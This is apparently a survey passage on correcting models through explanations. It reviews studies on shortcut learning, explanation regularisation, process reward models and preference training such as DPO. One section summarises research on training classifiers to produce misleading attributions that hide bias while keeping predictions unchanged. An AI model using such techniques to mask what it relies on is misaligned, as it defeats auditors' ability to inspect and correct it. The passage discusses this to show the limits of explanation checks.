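Simulated feedback remains common. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label the person in a photograph as male or female. Such networks often rely on objects or scenery that happen to appear more often with one gender. The dataset had 1,830 photographs, split equally between the genders, with exact outlines of the people. The researchers simulated feedback by marking everything outside the outline as irrelevant.

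They first trained a network without corrections, then selected five images per round for feedback. They chose either images the network was uncertain about or images it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. They applied the feedback through counterexamples, the gradient penalty or both, in 22 settings altogether.

| Setting | Accuracy | Overlap between explanation and person |
|---|---|---|
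| No correction | 74.58% | 0.316 |
| Most accurate: one counterexample per uncertain image | 75.42% | 0.343 |
| Second most accurate: both methods, confident images | 74.85% | 0.463 |
| Best overlap: five counterexamples per confident image | 66.10% | 0.502 |
| Least accurate: both methods, uncertain images | 62.88% | 0.372 |

The overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the highlighted region and the person, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 to 1.

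Satriani and colleagues see the best result as a sign that correction can improve accuracy. But the gain of 0.84 points is about two of the 257 test images, and the standard error of an accuracy near 75% on that many images is about 2.7 points. The gain may even be a single image, because the stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 1,712, which is 118 short of the full dataset, and 74.58% and 75.42% match 88 and 89 out of 118 when rounded.

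Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 settings, while the overlap with the person rose in 18. Accuracy may have fallen because the corrections worked. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones, so the background still helps predict the label, and a network that ignores it is likely to be less accurate. The sugar beet classifier lost accuracy on its original test images for this reason. But the counterexamples also contained inverted and distorted backgrounds, which may have made training harder. Testing on photographs with swapped backgrounds would have distinguished the two explanations.

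Satriani and colleagues also report that errors became more evenly divided between men and women. In the setting with the best overlap, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. This small gain in balance does not justify the increase in total errors, which raised misclassified women from about 13.7% to 17.6% of all test images.

How the images were chosen had a clearer effect. Images the network was confident about gave better overlap than uncertain ones in all 11 matched comparisons, and better accuracy in eight. This makes sense if the aim is to find right answers given for the wrong reasons, because confident predictions are more likely to be right. It also gives a late start one advantage, since selecting images by confidence requires a trained model.

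### Does seeing the model help?

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without a model, so their study gives the clearest evidence on the effect of seeing one. The 741 participants wrote new questions instead of marking existing examples, and those who worked with a model saw its answers but not its explanations. Everyone received base pay of $0.75 for five questions, which took two to three minutes in pilot studies. Those working with a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

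Training a model on questions that had fooled BERT usually made it worse on question sets from other sources. But the researchers also trained models on a random sample of all the questions people wrote while trying to fool BERT, including ones it answered correctly. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers were exactly correct, averaged over the 12 outside question sets.

| Training questions | Used alone | Added to 23,100 existing questions |
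|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 42.6% | 47.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 38.0% | 42.2% |

Most of the harm therefore came from throwing away the questions that BERT could answer. People who saw the model wrote questions that were, on average, almost as useful as ordinary ones. *Dynabench* (2021) recommends mixing questions aimed at a model with ordinary ones, and the higher scores in the last column fit that advice.

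These results may not apply to explanations. People trying to fool a model have a reason to avoid examples it handles well, while people marking an irrelevant background don't. But a developer who collects corrections only where a model fails could end up with a similarly skewed sample.

### Equal minutes

Kaushik and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions, and most of the other experiments compared equal numbers of marks. Joshi and colleagues compared labels with rationales using equal amounts of annotation time, but they collected both before training. No published study seems to compare annotating in advance with correcting a trained model's explanations when people have the same amount of time for each.

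The closest experiment is an older one, in *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009). Its models divide a text into fields, such as the rent and contact details in an advert for an apartment. Annotators can label individual words instead of whole texts, for instance by noting that "call" usually belongs to the contact details.

The researchers timed a few people, then simulated ten minutes of work at those speeds: 4 seconds to label a word, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label each word or symbol within a text. The table shows the percentage of words and symbols that the resulting model put in the right field.

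| What the ten minutes went on | Apartment adverts | Research references |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the model was uncertain about | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Words, chosen at random | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| Words, best choice without the model | 72.6 | 85.0 |
| Words, chosen using the model's uncertainty | 74.6 | 88.1 |

For the same simulated time, having the model help choose which words to label added 2 to 3 points. On the adverts, most of the improvement over labelling texts came simply from labelling words, which people could do before training. On the references, the model's choices accounted for more of the improvement.

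This supports the idea that a model can direct people's effort well, but the simulated annotator gave the same answer about a word regardless of how the word was chosen. Three real people also tried the system and saw the model's predictions for each word. Nobody labelled words without the model's help, so this test can't separate the value of the model's questions from the value of word labels. Druck and colleagues also report that the model took 4 to 6 minutes to retrain between rounds, so anyone comparing methods over equal time has to decide whether to count that wait.

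In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) ran a larger live test with a faster program. Five members of his research group trained text classifiers on three datasets, with six minutes for each attempt. In one version, they labelled documents and words that the program selected, and could also type in their own words. In the other two, they labelled only documents, which the program chose by the classifier's uncertainty in one version and at random in the other.

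The version with words did better in 13 of the 15 trials. In one of the two exceptions, the person typed in four words and answered none of the classifier's questions about words. In the other, 71% of the words the person labelled belonged to a single class, which biased the classifier towards that class.

Labelling a suggested word took 3.2 seconds on average, typing in a new one took 5.9 seconds, and labelling a document took 10.8 seconds. So the advantage may come from words being quick to label rather than from anything people learned from the classifier.

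Another of Settles's experiments suggests how well a version without the model could perform. Given ten words for each class and a pool of unlabelled documents, but no labelled ones, the program told baseball messages from hockey messages with 96.9% accuracy. Typing in 20 words would take about two minutes. But a program had picked these words using the correct labels of all the training documents, and people working from memory might not think of equally good ones.

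### The missing experiment

A direct test needs fewer people than the four combinations suggest. Only the first difference, whether someone has seen the model, requires separate groups. The second concerns what a program does with the marks afterwards, so researchers can use each person's marks in both ways:

1. Choose an image task with two shortcuts, one that people would probably guess and one that they probably wouldn't but could recognise in an explanation. Don't tell the participants about either.
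2. Train a network without corrections.
3. Randomly assign people to mark irrelevant regions either with only the images and labels in front of them, or with the network's predictions and attributions as well. Give everyone the same tool and 60 minutes, including the time spent reading explanations.
4. Use each person's marks to train a new network from the start, and separately to correct the existing one. Keep the total number of epochs equal.
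5. Test all the networks on images in which neither shortcut predicts the label.

A third group should see the images the network selected, but not its predictions or explanations. Without this group, an advantage for the people who saw the predictions and explanations might come only from better-chosen images.

The number of participants depends on how much the resulting networks vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

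*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of accuracy within a group. If *σ* is 6 points and the difference is 3, that is 63 people per group, or 189 hours of work for all three. With 12 people per group, as in the income-prediction study, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points.

Researchers could also use the same data to test how realistic simulated feedback is. A program could take the marks of people who never saw the network, keep only those that overlap with the network's explanations, and use them to correct it. If the result matched what people achieved after seeing the explanations, researchers could trust simulations more. The shortcut that is hard to guess would be the hardest test, because the marks may not cover it.

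## Does a corrected explanation mean a corrected model?

Explanation regularisation trains a model to lower a penalty computed from its attributions, but the penalty can fall while the model keeps using the shortcut. This can happen whether people mark the data before training or object to the model's explanations afterwards, because both methods use the same kind of penalty.

### Satisfying the penalty while keeping the shortcut

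The gradient penalty applies only at the training examples. Suppose a shortcut feature *x* is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the model's score contains the term

3*x*² − 2*x*³

The gradient of this term is 6*x* − 6*x*², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero too. But the term rises from 0 to 1 when the shortcut appears, so the prediction still depends on it.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a small network that was supposed to ignore one of two features. The gradient for that feature was close to zero at every training point, but the boundary between the classes curved, so the feature could still change the prediction. A strong penalty on large parameters straightened the boundary, but smoothing a model this much can reduce accuracy.

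Their alternative is to change the marked region during training and require the model to answer correctly even under the most damaging change. They tested it on a harder Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, the gradient penalty 72.5%, and two versions of the new method about 68%. Combining either version with the gradient penalty gave 96.9%. The gradient penalty alone had apparently also weakened the digit's influence on the model's predictions.

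A language model can also satisfy the penalty through its attention. Ferreira and colleagues trained the attention in a model's top layer to match human marks on film reviews, then compared the marks with several other attributions. The scores in the first five rows are the percent chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| | No marks | Top-layer attention trained | Attention across all layers forced to match |
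|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention across all layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 score on Yelp reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

Training the top layer greatly improved the attribution it targeted but barely affected most of the others. Ferreira and colleagues suspect the model kept using unmarked words in its lower layers, which the penalty doesn't reach. When they forced attention across all layers to match the marks, every attribution improved, but the model did worse on unfamiliar reviews. A program had derived the training marks from people's ratings of short phrases, so gaps in the marks may explain some of that loss.

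### Why a feedback loop is more exposed

In a feedback loop, the explanation is often both the training target and the evidence that the correction worked. Someone who checked only the top-layer attention in this experiment would have seen it move much closer to the marks and might have stopped there. Developers who annotate in advance can make the same mistake, but they don't need an attribution to know when to stop.

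A loop can stop too early even when the explanations are accurate. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) studied the case where someone receives a trained model and has only a few images to check it with. If none of those images contains the shortcut, every explanation can look right. In their test, 70% of the 8s in the training data had a small artefact in the corner. The network worked well on clean digits but lost about 30% of its accuracy when they added the artefact to every test image.

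Their remedy weakens whatever the approved examples don't use. It multiplies the activity *a* of each neuron by

*c* = E[*a*²] / (E[*a*²] + *λ*)

where E[*a*²] is the neuron's average squared activity on the approved examples and *λ* sets the strength of the pruning. With *λ* = 1, a neuron with an average of 4 keeps 80% of its activity, and one that never responds is switched off. This nearly closed the gap between clean digits and digits with the artefact.

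On skin lesions, a refined version raised accuracy on images with coloured patches by more than 10 points. Retraining on patch-free images left that accuracy almost unchanged, so keeping a shortcut out of later training data doesn't necessarily remove it from the model. Pruning can remove useful features that the approved examples don't use. On a task with photographs of mountain bikes, no method improved accuracy when the shortcut was present.

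### Marks in the wrong place

Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the human marks caused it. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often rely on which answers are common for each type of question and make little use of the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by using different answer frequencies in training and testing.

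HINT and a similar method, SCR, train the model to be more sensitive to the regions people consider important. Shrestha and colleagues compared human importance scores with random scores and with inverted scores, which favour the irrelevant regions.

| Importance scores | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
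| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, new in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Without either method, the model scored 40.1% on the test and 84.0% in training. All the variants gained 8 or 9 points on the test, and the differences between human, inverted and random scores weren't significant.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation could correct an answer without changing how the model uses the image. In a made-up example, suppose a model has to choose between "tennis" and "baseball", and tennis is the answer to 80% of such questions in training. This frequency adds log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in favour of tennis. If a photograph of a baseball game adds −1, the total is 0.39 and the model wrongly answers "tennis". If regularisation halves the effect of the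 frequency to 0.69 and the photograph still adds −1, the total becomes −0.31 and the model correctly answers "baseball".

To test this explanation, they dropped the importance scores and trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the training questions, alongside the usual training on the correct answers. The model reached 48.9% accuracy on the test. On VQAv2, where answer frequencies are similar in training and testing, HINT and SCR with human scores lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, which also fits the explanation.

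The human scores improved the explanations slightly. The region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions in 30% of cases with HINT and 20% with SCR, more often than with inverted or random scores. But accuracy did not visibly improve.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests underestimate how much good marks help, because many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them properly. In another dataset, GQA, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marked only 2.6. Better marks might therefore do more than random ones. The results of Shrestha and colleagues still show that a gain on VQA-CPv2 is poor evidence that a model looks in the right place.

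### When human marks beat random ones

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar control on text in *BERT, are you paying attention?* (2026). They trained the attention of BERT and DeBERTa, a newer language model, on either words that people had marked or the same number of randomly chosen words. The tasks were detecting sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something).

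Marking random words often improved accuracy about as much as using human marks. To find out why, the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was no real pattern to learn. With ordinary training, BERT began to memorise the wrong labels after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Training with either kind of mark prevented this, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from added noise that makes memorising harder.

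They also explained the predictions with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words. When attention matched the human marks more closely, the SHAP explanations did not.

The result was different when they planted a shortcut. In some of 500 film reviews, they changed the punctuation to exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. The table shows F1 scores on reviews with ordinary punctuation and on reviews with the shortcut reversed. The attention penalty was squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa.

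| Model and share of training reviews changed | Test punctuation | No marks | Random words | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| BERT, 25% | Reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| BERT, 75% | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| BERT, 75% | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | Reversed | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
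| DeBERTa, 75% | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | Reversed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Human marks clearly reduced reliance on the shortcut in several of these cases, though SHAP didn't reflect the improvement. But the results depend on the penalty. With squared error, human and random marks gave DeBERTa identical scores. Each figure also averages only three runs.

The third and fourth rows show why it helps to test a model both with and without the shortcut. Human marks taught BERT to use the words of a review when the punctuation was ordinary, but BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time the shortcut was present.

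### Can developers tell in advance which marks will help?

The score that Kamp and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether marks help is called sufficiency:

sufficiency = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | marked words only)

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.70 from the full text and 0.90 from the marked words alone, the sufficiency is −0.20. A low value seems to mean that the marks contain the important information, so training on them should help.

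For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and improvement across six tasks was −0.49. This is the expected direction, but with so few tasks it isn't significant (*p* = 0.33). The correlations for the other three models were weak or absent.

Individual examples even showed the opposite pattern for BERT. On the argument task where BERT gained most from the marks, it was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of examples with the highest sufficiency than on the tenth with the lowest. Part of this gap probably follows from the formula. Sufficiency can't exceed the probability from the full text, so it can reach 0.8 only if the ordinary model gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.8.

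Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and they rename it "contextual impact". Developers therefore still have to train with the marks and test the result.

### Models trained to give misleading attributions

Some researchers have deliberately changed a model's explanations without changing its behaviour. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier there is another that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but produces almost any chosen explanation. The proof covers gradients and two related attribution methods.

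A model's explanation can change without changing its predictions on realistic data, because such data covers only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. Adding 5*x*<sub>1</sub> − 5*x*<sub>2</sub> to the model's score changes no prediction, but it changes one gradient by 5 and the other by −5. Images have many more directions in which realistic data doesn't vary. If realistic images have *D* pixels but vary in only *d* dimensions, the average squared difference between the model's explanation and a chosen one can be as small as *d*/*D*, with the attributions suitably scaled.

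*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that LIME and SHAP, like gradient-based explanations, can fail to reveal a model's bias. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises related work in which a tiny change to the input greatly changes the attribution but hardly affects the prediction.

Anders and colleagues train networks to give misleading explanations, using a loss with the same form as explanation regularisation. Both losses have one term for the outputs and one for the distance between the explanation and a target. A low explanation loss is therefore weak evidence about what the model uses, even when an annotator marked the target in good faith.

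### Three checks

A careful team would compare the corrected model with the original in three ways.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Explain both models with a method that training didn't use | Whether the correction changed only one kind of explanation | Whether the model has stopped using the shortcut |
| Train another model with random marks | Whether the content of the human marks made a difference | Whether either model is free of the shortcut |
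| Test with the shortcut removed, then reversed | How far predictions depend on this shortcut | Whether the model uses other shortcuts |

The second explanation method can make a corrected model look uncorrected. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) corrected a Decoy MNIST network with the gradient penalty, which fully restored test accuracy. Input gradients then highlighted none of the swatch area, but Grad-CAM still highlighted 13% and LIME 32%.

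Two explanation methods can also both be wrong about the same model. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained so that their gradients always pointed to the top left corner. Accuracy stayed the same, but the maps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM became uninterpretable too. It helps to test the second method beforehand on a model whose reasons for its predictions are known. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers planted features in photographs of birds so that the models could learn only from those features. On average, even the best method, SHAP, placed only 69% of its attribution on the planted features.

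For a fair control, the random marks should cover as many words or pixels as the human ones, and the team should tune both models equally. If the two models do equally well, the human marks probably added little. But random marks can also cover the shortcut by chance, especially if a program draws new ones in every epoch, and then they may actually correct the model.

Changing the shortcut in the test data is the most direct check, because it measures the model's behaviour. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) used this check on chest X-rays. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one camera view, and in testing most came from the other. The study measured the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one) and how much the input gradients overlapped with the regions doctors had marked.

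| Method | AUC with the view reversed | Overlap with marked regions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask, a gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff, which makes internal activity similar with and without the background | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The method with the best explanations predicted no better than chance, while the one with the best predictions had slightly worse explanations than the uncorrected model. The uncorrected model's AUC was well below 0.5, which means it was relying on the camera view. GradMask seems to have reduced this reliance without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia, which the explanations alone wouldn't have shown.

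Removing the shortcut shows whether the model can manage without it, while reversing it shows whether the model still follows the shortcut when it points to the wrong answer. The model may also do poorly because the edited images look unlike anything in its training data. Making the same edit to images where it shouldn't matter helps rule this out. The team can only remove or reverse a shortcut it knows about, so this test will usually miss a fault that nobody noticed while annotating or inspecting the model.

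## Does the same choice arise in language models trained on human feedback?

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further. People can help by writing explanations or worked solutions for the model to imitate, or by judging the reasoning and answers that a trained model produces.

| With classifiers | With language models |
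|---|---|
| Mark the relevant words or pixels before training | Write explanations or solutions to imitate |
| Correct a trained model's explanations | Judge the steps or answers that a trained model writes |
| Use corrections to one model to train another | Train one model on judgements of another model's answers |

The match is loose. "Before training" here means before the further training, because the model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text.

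### Learning from written explanations

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models to give a label and then a written explanation. For a family sitting down to dinner and a couple playing in the tide with their son, the model should write "contradiction" and then explain that a family can't do both at once. The probability of the whole output is

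P(label, explanation | input) = P(label | input) × P(explanation | input, label)

The first factor doesn't contain the explanation. Learning to explain can therefore affect the label only indirectly, through the parameters that both tasks share.

The researchers compared these models with ones trained on labels alone, testing both on "hard" sentence pairs, for which shortcuts in the training data point to the wrong label. For example, training pairs containing the word "sleeping" were usually labelled "contradiction", so a pair that contains it but has another label may be hard. The table shows the accuracy of four of their six models on these pairs when trained on labels alone, and the change when explanations were added.

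| Model | 1,000 training pairs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9 (+1.4) | 71.1 (−4.5) | 80.7 (−2.8) |
| T5-base | 67.4 (little change) | 76.9 (−2.0) | 83.1 (−1.7) |
| GPT2-medium | 47.6 (+3.6) | 65.1 (+1.3) | 76.5 (little change) |
| BART-large | 73.8 (+2.0) | 82.3 (little change) | 88.0 (little change) |

Explanations tended to help when there was little data and to hurt when there was more. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones in the same family. Results on commonsense questions were more mixed.

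The content of the explanations mattered. When BART-large learned from 1,000 pairs with mismatched explanations, its accuracy on hard pairs fell by 2.5 points instead of rising by 2.0. For the models that answered questions about photographs, by contrast, random importance scores worked as well as human ones. On commonsense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

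In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) instead gave the model explanations as extra input. Many of the explanations gave away the answer, so the fairest test uses the 59 questions whose explanations added background knowledge without revealing the answer. A model trained without explanations got 40.7% of these right. A model trained with explanations for 5% of its examples got 59.9% right, or about 11 more questions.

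But the model had learned to use the explanations as hints, and it achieved this only when it also received a human explanation with each test question. Without one, its accuracy on the full test set was 53.8%, compared with 57.0% for the model that had never seen explanations. When all the training examples had explanations, accuracy without them at test time fell to 48.2%.

The explanations also introduced a new shortcut, because in one dataset the correct option always came first in them. A model trained on 5% of the explanations reached 93.9% accuracy with the sentences in their usual order, but only 76.7% when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

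All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the exact effects may not carry over to current ones. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained two larger models, with 3 and 9 billion parameters, to imitate answers from an existing dataset. Both models could already follow instructions. The researchers tested each model in seven languages, and imitation lowered the average score in 13 of the 14 cases, by up to 10.7 points. Training the models to prefer their better answers over their worse ones changed scores by between −1.3 and +3.6 points.

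This comparison of imitation and judgement has two flaws. The non-English answers were machine translations, which probably made them worse. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was also 40 times higher for imitation, and large adjustments are more likely to damage what a model already knows. Still, adding good-looking answers to the training data can clearly make a capable model worse. This fits the finding that OLMo2-7B did worse when trained on Qwen's worked solutions than on its own.

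### Judging the reasoning step by step

The alternative is to let the model write the solution and have people check it. The best-known early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected feedback on a model's solutions to competition maths problems. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. They knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

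The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. One model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

The labels were used to train a second model, called a process reward model, instead of the first. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a score of 0.85, and lowering the last probability to 0.20 reduces the score to 0.19. The first model writes many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

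With this method, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% when its reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method of collecting feedback is still relevant.

Most of the labels came from a form of active learning. The researchers showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the reward model must have missed a mistake in them. They retrained the reward model between rounds. They estimate that each label on a solution chosen this way is worth 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

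The 2.6 figure, though, comes from a test in which a large reward model, rather than people, labelled the steps for smaller reward models, because collecting human feedback twice would have cost too much. The large model was another simulated annotator, although it had learned from real people. The researchers also selected all the solutions at once in this test. When they tried retraining the selecting model between rounds, as they had when people did the labelling, training became unstable and the results were no better.

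The selection also limits what else the data can be used for. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, and Lightman and colleagues say this skew would be a problem when training a model that judges only final answers. Selected labels can cause a similar problem when used to train a successor model.

### Can a program label the steps?

Checking hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is expensive, so many later projects use Monte Carlo estimation instead. A program takes a partial solution, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer is right. In a common version, the program labels a step as correct if at least one attempt succeeds.

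If a step contains an arithmetic error but two of eight attempts repair it, the program labels the wrong step as correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this kind of labeling error. The program can also label a correct step as wrong when the problem is too hard for the model to finish.

*SCAN* (2025) points out that Monte Carlo labels measure whether the completing model can still reach the answer. The labels therefore depend partly on the model, since a different one might repair the error or fail to finish the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that these labels agree poorly with human ones however capable the model is and however many attempts it makes.

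In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three kinds of step labels. They measured how well each model located the first error in a solution, and how often it picked a solution with the right final answer from a set of eight.

| Source of the labels | Solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing one of eight (accuracy) |
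|---|---|---|---|
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Models trained on human labels were clearly best at finding errors, even with less than a third as much data. Their advantage came from the hard problems, with a score of 44.3 on olympiad-level problems against 19.8 for models trained on Monte Carlo labels. The Monte Carlo models scored higher on primary-school problems, at 74.0 against 68.2.

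The order reverses in the last column, where the differences are small. That test counts a solution with faulty steps as a success if the final answer is right, and Monte Carlo labels likewise measure whether the right answer is reached. None of the three beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. Someone who looked only at this test might conclude that human step labels are not worth paying for.

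The human labels were for different solutions from the other two sets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' source. However, a reward model built on Qwen still learned to find errors from human labels on a GPT-4-based model's solutions, which suggests that this feedback can transfer between models. Whether an algebraic step is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so this kind of feedback should be easier to reuse than an objection to one model's attributions.

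Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also kept only the solutions for which the language-model judge and Monte Carlo estimation agreed on where the error was. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all of it.

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, and uses them to train a model that checks proofs written in ordinary language. These labels don't depend on whether another model can finish the proof. They are a good substitute for human labels in mathematics, but no such program can check whether advice is kind or a story is interesting.

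### Whose answers should people judge?

For such tasks, developers usually collect preferences instead. People choose the better of two answers to the same request. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

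*L* = −log *σ*( *β* [ log(*π*(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>)) − log(*π*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>)) ] )

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one. *π* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability it assigned before this training. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a setting, often 0.1. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626.

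The two answers can come from the model that developers are training or from other models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually collect preferences once and reuse them, because human feedback is slow and expensive. But a model's own answers may show faults that the stored ones don't. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that only a model's own replies show whether it asks a clarifying question, declines or softens its answer. This is much like the argument for correcting the faults a trained classifier actually shows.

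Two studies compared the two sources using the same training method. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the first three models in the table, and *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested the last two. The numbers are win rates against a reference model's answers, adjusted for length.

| Model | Before | Trained on other models' answers | Trained on its own answers |
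|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |

Neither a model's own answers nor those of other models are always better for training. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from its own. Zephyr's results fit this account. After a first round of training on other models' answers, a second round on its own answers raised its win rate to 33.3%, while a second round on other models' answers reached only 23.8%.

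The better source of training answers also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi found that Llama-3.1 did 5.7 points better in maths and 7.0 points better in coding when trained on its own answers rather than others', but 2.9 points worse in creative writing and 3.3 points worse in personal recommendations. An equal mix of both sources gave the best overall results, 29.4% for Llama-3.1 and 20.6% for Tulu. The researchers kept the number of pairs the same, so the gain doesn't come from more data.

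Other models' answers can also help simply because they are better. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B improved Mistral-Base more than its own did, but the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Gemma-2 learned more from their own. *CroCo* tested a 9-billion-parameter model on answers from a weaker 3-billion-parameter model. With training on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 from the larger model's own answers. *CroCo* concludes that whether the answers are the model's own matters more than how good they are, but this small difference could easily come from the other model being weaker.

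Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred answers matters most and that of the rejected ones much less. They also derive the model that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently:

*π* ∝ (*π*<sub>w</sub>/*π*<sub>l</sub>)<sup>1/*β*</sup> · *π*<sub>ref</sub>

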